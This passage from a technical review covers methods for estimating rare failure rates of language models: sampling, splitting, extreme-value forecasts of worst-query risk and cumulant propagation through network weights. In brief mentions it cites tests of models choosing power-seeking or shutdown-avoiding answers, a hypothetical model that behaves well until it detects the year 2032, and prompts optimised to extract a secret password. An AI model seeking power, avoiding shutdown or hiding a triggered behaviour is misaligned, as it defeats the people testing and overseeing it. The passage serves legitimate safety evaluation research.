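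Angell and colleagues used an AI grader, and its errors could account for part of the increase. If the grader had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each acceptable answer, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 acceptable answers to a request. The request would then count as having led to a harmful answer when it never did.

The researchers made versions of the models that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted the results to estimate the original models' failure rate for each request. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

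This is good evidence that the method works down to about that level. Below it, 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check an estimate. One failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which the 10,000 answers included no failures. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the experiment cannot show whether they are right.

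Rewording a request often changed its estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the models. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even if the other 24 never led to a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the original rate. A failure rate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails when users ask for the same thing in their own words. Estimates for many prompts are more useful, and researchers can also extrapolate from the highest of them to untested prompts.

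### Checking estimates of rarer events

To study much rarer events, researchers have mostly replaced harmful answers with something easier to measure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. In place of failures, it studied stories that are hard to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

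Their method starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours hard-to-read text, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The researchers ran it with several strengths of this preference, then combined and reweighted the results to recover the original distribution. They compared this with 4.2 million ordinary stories, which took about as much computation to generate.

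The reweighted samples covered levels of difficulty that never appeared in the ordinary samples, with probability densities orders of magnitude lower. The estimates were rough at the extremes. Some changed by nearly their full value when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, so the researchers consider them likely to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Many of the rare stories repeated one syllable over and over, and the model assigned this text a surprisingly high probability even though its training stories contained nothing similar.

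Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. In most of their tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, including those that don't end up in the output. Adding up the probabilities of the token being tested over many ordinary outputs gives an accurate rate even if that token never appears. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by simple counting would take about 100 billion outputs.

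Their method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the token more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million adjustable numbers, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for a typical event of this kind were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. This margin is wide, but 128 ordinary samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

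Yang and colleagues also tried the approach of Dorman and colleagues on events with known probabilities, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They suggest that small changes to existing text rarely lead to a failure that looks very different from that text.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Suppose the airline defines a failure as quoting a fee that is wrong by at least $500, and this happens once in a million messages. If $L_1$ to $L_5$ are smaller errors of increasing size and $F$ is the failure, then

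$$P(F) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(F \mid L_5).$$

If each of the six steps has a probability of one in ten, the product is one in a million.

The airline starts with 1,000 random messages and keeps the 100 with the largest errors. It copies these and changes the copies at random, keeping only changes that leave the error at least as large as the smallest among those 100. The changes must also preserve the mix that real traffic has among messages with errors at least that large. Once it has 1,000 messages again, it keeps the worst 100 and repeats the process. If the messages in each round were independent, six rounds would give a standard error of about 23%, which ordinary sampling would need about 18 million messages to match. In practice, copies resemble each other, so the standard error is larger, and each new message usually takes several attempted changes.

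The method needs a score that shows how close a message is to causing a failure. If small errors come from rounding and $500 errors from confusing two currencies, the first few rounds may discard every message that could have led to a failure. Some failures have no obvious score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. It is easy to tell whether the agent deleted the data, but hard to tell how close it came to doing so.

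Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's test. They measure how close the model is to outputting the chosen token by subtracting the highest score of any other token from that token's score. The model outputs the token when the difference is above zero. They change the activations just before the output, which can vary smoothly, instead of the input text. To keep the activations realistic, they fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to activations from ordinary inputs. The fit is only approximate, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

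Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a related method to partly written answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem more likely than the rest to end in failure. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and only 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196, so that each group keeps its total weight. If five of the 50 copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

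The original model writes every word, so nobody has to build an altered copy. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates are right on average however the partial answers are grouped, although poor grouping makes the estimates less precise. They got the best results by grouping partial answers by the model's activations early on and by a grader's score later.

In the main example, a small model given the opening of a children's story wrote toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate from one version of Weighted Ensemble differed from this rate by 1%. The average from the method of Angell and colleagues was 35% too high.

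The difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference rate came from about a million ordinary samples with only about 13 failures, which gives it a standard error of about 28% of the rate. The standard deviation across single Weighted Ensemble runs was also large, at about 1.7 times the rate. Liu and colleagues calculated that the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in this example, a far smaller gain than Yang and colleagues found for much rarer events.

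### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare these methods, researchers need a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an estimate is. Squared error is a poor choice for rare events because a tenfold error on a rate of one in 100,000 counts 100 million times as much as a tenfold error on a rate of one in a billion. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the more common events.

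Other losses depend on the ratio between the estimate and the true rate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, it is

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1.$$

This measure is zero when the estimate is correct, grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, and is undefined when the estimate is exactly zero. That is awkward because methods that search for failures often find none, which makes their estimate zero. Wu and Hilton applied a formula to every estimate to replace the zeros with small positive numbers. They chose the formula's constants using the true rates of other tokens, which a developer would not have in practice.

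A good loss should also be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a tester thinks a chatbot's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The probability that the next message fails is then the average of the two, about one in 20,000. With the Itakura–Saito loss, the tester gets the best expected score by reporting that figure. The squared error of the logarithm, another common choice, is not proper, because the tester would get a better expected score by reporting one in 100,000.

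Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of proper scoring rules that stay finite at zero:

$$\int_{r}^{\hat r} \frac{t-r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much worse it is to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it by the same factor. The two errors count about equally when $\alpha$ is 1.5, and underestimates count more when $\alpha$ is higher. The next table compares squared error with the new loss, after adjusting both for the size of the true rate.

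| Loss | Estimate 10 times too low | Estimate 10 times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Squared error of the logarithm (base 10) | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Parulekar and Liu, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | Large but finite |

Which method did best depended on the loss function. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

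The search methods that did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Without the formula that replaced those zeros, these methods no longer beat the splitting method under the balanced loss on the one-layer and four-layer models.

A developer should therefore choose the loss according to how much harm overestimates and underestimates would do. A method that tends to overestimate may be better if the failure is a dangerous drug dose, while one with more balanced errors may be better if each high estimate leads to weeks of unnecessary investigation. Small differences between methods can be due to chance. For a token with a true rate of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four examples, so even the rate measured from them has a standard error of nearly 50%.

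### What the methods require

Most of these experiments used small models with publicly available weights, giving short answers to single prompts. Companies with the most widely used chatbots run far larger models, often as agents that take many steps. The computation required may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since Dorman and colleagues needed about a billion tokens for their analysis, and Google's models process that many in a few seconds. But longer outputs make importance weights more uneven, and nobody has shown that the methods remain accurate over hundreds of steps.

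Importance sampling with an altered model requires the exact probabilities that the original and altered models give to each answer, which outside testers often cannot get. The basic method of Dorman and colleagues needs only the text the model produces. The same is true of a version of Weighted Ensemble that groups partial answers by a grader's score, but it was less accurate than the version that uses activations in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues.

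*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses multilevel splitting to estimate how often language models give extremely long answers. It covers ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access only to prompts and responses. Some estimates took as few as 200 queries. The researchers needed prompts that they could change gradually, so they converted random numbers into strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary. People do not write prompts this way, and the estimated rates varied with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the rates as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often such long answers occur in real use.

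All the methods also need a definition of failure, and changing it later can make old samples misleading. Liu and colleagues tested this with another story prompt by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the reference rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. With samples drawn for the stricter definition, the method of Angell and colleagues gave 0.012%, less than half the new rate, because its altered model's samples were concentrated on the original failures. The Weighted Ensemble versions that used activations came within about 2% of the new rate, since their samples still represented everything the original model might write.

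## Forecasting unseen failures from near misses

A pass/fail test treats a reply that was almost certain to be acceptable the same as one that was acceptable by luck. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method that uses this difference. It starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer will show a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will probably not produce a bad answer during a test, but it is much more likely to do so than most queries.

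The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. A developer can therefore measure them on 1,000 queries and forecast how high they will be across 100,000.

### From ten scores to a forecast

Suppose the airline wants to know how likely its chatbot is to reply "All our tickets are fully refundable", which is false. Even if that reply never appears, the airline can calculate its exact probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn. It does this for 1,000 random customer messages and then takes four steps.

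1. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper limit, so a forecast can never come out above 100%.
2. It keeps the ten highest scores and notes what share $S$ of the messages scored at least that high, from 1 in 1,000 for the top score to 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
3. It fits a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to those ten points.
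4. It extends the line to a share of 1 in $n$, where $n$ is the number of messages it expects in use. The forecast score is

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

and the forecast probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the other eight fall on the line between them. The highest and tenth-highest scores are −2.22 and −2.91, which gives $a = -3.32$ and $b = -14.28$. For 100,000 messages, $Q$ is −0.83 and the forecast probability is 10%.

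On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages halves the exponent, so the top probability rises from $10^{-8}$ in 100 messages to $10^{-4}$ in 1,000, $10^{-2}$ in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ in 100,000. If the airline had collected one reply to each of its 1,000 test messages, it would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of seeing the false sentence.

### Three quantities to forecast

The 10% figure is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The same line gives the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, about one message in 5.4 million would get the false sentence more than half the time.

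The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

For 100,000 random messages, the worst would probably have an elicitation probability of only around 10%, but the line gives an aggregate risk of about 44% because many small risks add up.

The example also shows why an ordinary average can mislead. The average elicitation probability in the test is about one in 9 million. If the line holds, the average over all customer messages is about one in 175,000, about 50 times higher, because most of the risk comes from messages too rare to appear in the test. The airline could therefore greatly underestimate its failure rate even if it measured every test message perfectly.

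### Why the highest scores might follow a line

Engineers who design dams must plan for floods higher than any on record. Many use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that if the rescaled maximum of independent draws approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families.

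- In the Gumbel family, each further step up in the score cuts the remaining share by about the same factor. If one score in 100 is above 5 and one in 1,000 is above 6, about one in 10,000 will be above 7. On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line.
- In the Fréchet family, the share falls more and more slowly, so very high scores are more common than the line implies and the forecast is too low.
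- In the reverse Weibull family, scores have an upper limit. The line continues past it, so the forecast is too high.

Anthropic's researchers assume the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with training. A model's errors on new text shrink in a regular way with more training, and searching more queries for the worst one is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

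*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains a related pattern statistically. When a model makes repeated attempts at many tasks, its overall success rate follows a power law, although on each task the chance of still having no success falls exponentially. The paper attributes the power law to how widely the success probability varies between tasks, without describing anything inside the network.

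The theorem also does not establish how far into the tail a sample has to reach before the line is a good approximation. *Extremes Overview* compares a bell curve with a curve whose tails are very slightly heavier. The probabilities of a value more than 2 units from the centre differ by only 1%. At 4 units they differ by a factor of 6, and at 7 units by a factor of 130,000. With a small sample, one could hardly tell which curve the data came from.

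### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Anthropic's researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each, meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers forecast the worst-query risk from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the highest risk measured in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

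For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The averages below are on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low.

| Quantity | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
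| Aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 47-fold, which is consistent with this if the other 28% were off by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of those large errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. Forecasts improved with larger evaluation sets. According to Anthropic's summary, 86% were within a factor of ten when the evaluation set had 900 queries and the deployment had 90,000.

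The straight line was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. The researchers expect an unbiased method to be too low 50% of the time, so the line tends to overestimate. But even the exact one-in-$n$ level would be too low about 63% of the time, because at least one of $n$ random queries exceeds it that often.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts were off by about 1.5-fold on average, compared with 3-fold for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would not rise. But these forecasts went only up to 10,000 queries, and a key term can appear in a harmless answer. Angell and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu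 both suggest that their sampling methods could estimate elicitation probabilities more accurately and with less computation.

The researchers also tried 100,000 versions of the instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would most want a forecast when no instruction in the evaluation set had made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 points for the line and 18 for the log-normal fit.

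### Noise, bends and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why such forecasts fail. They split the error in the forecast score into three parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = \text{noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing kind}.$$

The noise comes from relying on ten scores and from chance in which queries arrive after release. It would exist even if the tail were perfectly straight, and apart from its scale it has the same distribution for every model. It also raises the forecast on average. With ten scores, a straight tail and 100 times as many queries in deployment as in the test, the average forecast is right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this upward bias as the favourable direction for safety. In one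 of the paper's experimental settings, no other way of extrapolating from the ten scores could have reduced the mean squared noise by more than about half.

Curvature is a gradual bend in the tail. The forecast tends to be too low if high scores thin out more slowly further along the tail, and too high if they thin out faster.

A kind of message that is missing from the test is more dangerous. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the airline contains a pasted email from a travel agent, and the chatbot answers half of these messages with the false sentence. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 messages in use would contain about ten. If the test missed them, the forecast probability of a false reply to the worst message would still be 10%, but the true probability would be 50%. The airline would expect about 0.6 false replies in use and get more than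 five on average.

When the test contains no such message, its ten highest scores are the same whether or not the chatbot has this weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that using more scores or replacing the line with a more flexible curve would not help the airline, because the data contain no information about the weakness.

They also tested the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They fitted the line to samples of 44 prompts.

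For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The samples were small, and the worst-case factors do not describe the usual error.

With 5,000 prompts instead of 44, the error on WildChat was often in the opposite direction. In one comparison of five measures, including reply length and prompt toxicity, the forecast for 50,000 prompts was too high on average for four. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these measures have an upper limit that the top prompts were approaching, but they could not confirm this with further checks. A developer therefore cannot rely on the built-in overestimate as a safety margin.

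### Training a model so that the forecast works

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training the model to make the forecast more accurate. Their *forecastability training* repeatedly splits a set of inputs at random into a small test part and a large deployment part. Each time, it fits the line to the test part, compares the forecast with the highest scores in the deployment part, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference.

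A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more likely to fail. In an early run, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment to the model that would raise a risk score, and penalises changes to ordinary behaviour.

In the first experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts had endings optimised by an algorithm to extract the password, so the test set usually contained none of these prompts and the deployment set usually contained some. On passwords the researchers had kept out of training, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and its typical error fell from nearly 60-fold to less than 2-fold. Ordinary training against leaks made the password about as safe, but together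 with a statistical correction to the forecast, it reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid that had many traps in rare layouts. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, and simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. Forecastability training did better only after a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

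In the first attempts with real toxic prompts, the penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour was applied to the wrong token, and the models ended up answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. Forecasts improved in those runs, but Schwarzer and Niekum do not count them. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left its ordinary replies intact and reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

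Training against a measurement can make it less informative. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model trained against it could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

The method still requires training data that contains the rare inputs. It can prepare a model for new passwords and for attacks like those in the training set, but the airline could not use it to remove a weakness to pasted emails if the training data contained none.

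### What justifies extending the line

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the far tail to follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A developer can check whether the tail is already straight by forecasting from 1,000 queries and comparing the forecast with the outcome of 100,000. Anthropic's results are good evidence that such forecasts often work over one to three orders of magnitude. Anthropic argues that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the plot.

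The extra distance matters more than that suggests, because a kind of query that makes up one in 10 million would almost never appear in a check of 100,000 but would appear about 100 times in a billion. Each substance's 100,000 queries also came from one model following one instruction, so they are probably more alike than messages from real users. Success on them is therefore weaker evidence about a population that may contain many rare kinds of query.

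The forecasts also assume that inputs have the same distribution in the test and in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment. A guarantee about the tail is more useful. If the airline knew that high-scoring messages were at most ten times as common in use as in the test, it could read the line at ten times the expected number of messages. In the example, that would raise the forecast for 100,000 messages from 10% to 32%. The forecast would still be noisy, so it would not be a strict upper bound.

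Developers can also shorten the extrapolation after release. Anthropic's researchers suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities on live queries and updating the line. This would catch a gradual bend early, but would catch a new kind of query only after someone had sent one.

Knowing the mechanism behind failures could show that a forecast is unreliable before a new kind of failure appears in the data. For example, suppose all the floods in a river's fifty years of records came from melting snow. An engineer who knows that hurricanes can reach the valley will not extrapolate from those records to larger floods, even if a straight line fits them well.

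Similarly, if the airline's engineers found that part of the network copies claims from pasted emails into replies, they would know that the line could jump at messages containing such emails. As with the pasted tables, they would still have to find out how common these messages are. If they searched a million logged messages and found about 100 with pasted emails, they could measure the elicitation probabilities of those 100 separately.

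But finding one mechanism does not rule out others. To be confident that the line holds up to a billion messages, the engineers would need to know every way the network can produce the false sentence, or at least an upper limit on the probability of the ways they have not found.

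## Estimating failure rates from a network's inner structure

All the methods so far need outputs from the system, even when they extrapolate to failures that nobody has seen. A failure rate calculated from the network's weights could cover inputs that no one has tested. Electronics engineers have tried something similar for decades, because they often have to predict how reliable a product will be before anyone builds it.

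### Handbooks and the physics of failure

From the 1960s, many of these engineers used MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook that lists typical failure rates for resistors, chips and other parts. In its simplest method, an engineer adds up the rates:

$$\lambda = \sum_i N_i\,\lambda_i\,\pi_i.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of parts of type $i$, $\lambda_i$ is their listed failure rate and $\pi_i$ is a correction for quality. Suppose a circuit board has 200 resistors that each fail twice per billion hours and ten chips that each fail 50 times per billion hours, with no quality correction. The board's predicted rate is 900 failures per billion hours, or about one every 127 years.

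This method quickly gives a failure rate for the whole product. But the listed rates came from records of older parts, and the sum leaves out failures from design mistakes, poor soldering or rough handling. Actual failure rates were often many times higher or lower than the handbook's predictions.

Critics such as Michael Pecht, an engineer at the University of Maryland, wanted to model the physics of failure instead. In electromigration, for example, an electric current slowly moves metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks. A standard formula for the wire's typical lifetime is

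$$t = A\,j^{-n}\,e^{E/kT},$$

where $j$ is the current density, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and engineers measure $A$, $n$ and $E$ in experiments. If $n$ is 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. If $E$ is 0.7 electronvolts, warming the wire from 55°C to 85°C makes it break about eight times sooner.

Engineers can use this formula to widen a wire before any has broken, which a list of average failure rates would not help them do. But the formula covers only one kind of failure. To calculate a failure rate from it, they also need to know how much the wires vary and what currents and temperatures customers will expose them to.

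A neural network is easier to study than a circuit board in that its weights do not wear out and its developer has an exact copy of them. Calculating a failure rate from the weights is hard, however, because the calculation can involve billions of them.

### Heuristic estimates

ARC, which ran the earlier experiments on rare outputs, is trying to make such calculations possible. Its approach goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general way to estimate the result of a calculation without doing all of it. A heuristic estimate of this kind treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not, and is then adjusted for that reason.

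Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, about one number in 430 would start a pair. But when n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for divisibility by 2 and other primes raises the estimate to one in 325, which agrees well with actual counts even though the calculation doesn't use them.

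ARC's *Competing with sampling* (Neyman et al., 2025) applies the idea to catastrophic failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while finding one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

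Assuming independence is risky. The 27 versions of the same program, for instance, kept failing together. In ARC's example, independence has to come from the structure of the network, so the estimate is only as reliable as the analysis of that structure.

### The conjecture that structure can match sampling

ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but it uses the term for an estimate that follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, and what people know of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the prediction of 0 for the other billion inputs, so it estimates an average of about one ten-millionth.

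In that example, sampling is probably right and the mechanistic estimate is far too low. A better mechanistic estimate requires an explanation of why the output is always 1. A cautious estimate is useful when tests are misleading. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model could pass any number of tests on ordinary inputs before then.

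The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of

$$\varepsilon^2 \times \text{the variance of a single run}.$$

According to the conjecture, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and humans don't need to be able to read it. In the first version of the conjecture, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many related questions, with the error averaged over a random choice of question.

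The main argument for the conjecture, which Christiano makes in *Returning to ARC*, is that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found reasons for surprising regularities. But an explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were that obscure, studying them would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it.

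Christiano thinks explanations of a network's behaviour very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He notes that nobody can yet predict from the weights how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems, though anyone can measure it by running the model.

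### One neuron

The most complete test of the idea so far uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a fixed function to the results, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Consider one neuron whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron first computes

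$$z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2.$$

The variable $z$ has mean 0 and variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so it also follows a standard bell curve. After ReLU, the output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and variance about 0.34.

If an output above 5 counts as a failure, the failure rate is one in 3.5 million. We can calculate this from the bell curve without running the neuron. Estimating it by sampling would take about 350 million runs for a standard error of 10% of the rate.

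The next layer is harder because the ReLU output does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero half the time and positive the other half. Under a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding 3 would be about 4 in a million. The true probability is 1.35 in 1,000, about 320 times higher.

*Cumulants* are numbers that describe such differences in shape. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, and fourth-order cumulants are related to how heavy its tails are. For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

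A short list of cumulants can describe the layers of a wide network quite accurately, because each neuron adds up many outputs from the layer before, and the distribution of a sum of many roughly independent numbers is close to a bell curve. For example, the sum of 256 independent ReLU outputs with equal weights is one sixteenth as skewed as a single output.

### From layer to layer

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method called cumulant propagation. The version that uses only means and covariances has four steps.

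1. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, in which every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. It multiplies by the layer's weights $W$. If the means are $\mu$ and the covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the new ones are exactly $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.
3. It applies ReLU. The method treats each neuron's value as a bell curve with the right mean and variance, and calculates the mean and variance of the output with a formula. It then multiplies the covariance between each pair of neurons by the probability that the first is above zero and by the probability that the second is.
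4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and reads off the mean of the final output.

To estimate a failure rate, the researchers replace the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the failure rate.

More accurate versions also carry third-order or fourth-order cumulants through the network. For 256 neurons, the third-order cumulants form a table of about 17 million numbers. Wu and colleagues store this table compressed, which makes the calculation faster without changing the result.

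The method has to calculate each neuron's variance more carefully than its covariances with other neurons, and odd-order versions also have to keep one summary number from the next order up. Without these details, the error did not shrink as networks became wider.

### How the estimates compare with sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that the best versions of cumulant propagation are faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width $n$. To reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while cumulant propagation takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It also requires the target error to be no larger than about $1/n$.

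The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and took the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method's mean squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations, which corresponds to a typical error about ten times smaller. With two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller.

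The advantage of cumulant propagation grew as the event became rarer. In one test on 205 networks, a "failure" was a final value above 3, and the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For failure rates around one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true rate. The typical error of 5,695 random runs would be about 1,000%, because nearly all such samples contain no failures and a single failure makes the estimate 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation still beat the alternatives at rates of nearly one in 57 million.

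The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so developers could use them in training. Ordinary training might never include an example of a very rare failure, but training a network to lower its calculated failure rate could make that failure less likely. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a simpler task, teaching one small network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

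### Depth, training and real inputs

Small errors build up from one layer to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with $L$ hidden layers, the squared error is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K},$$

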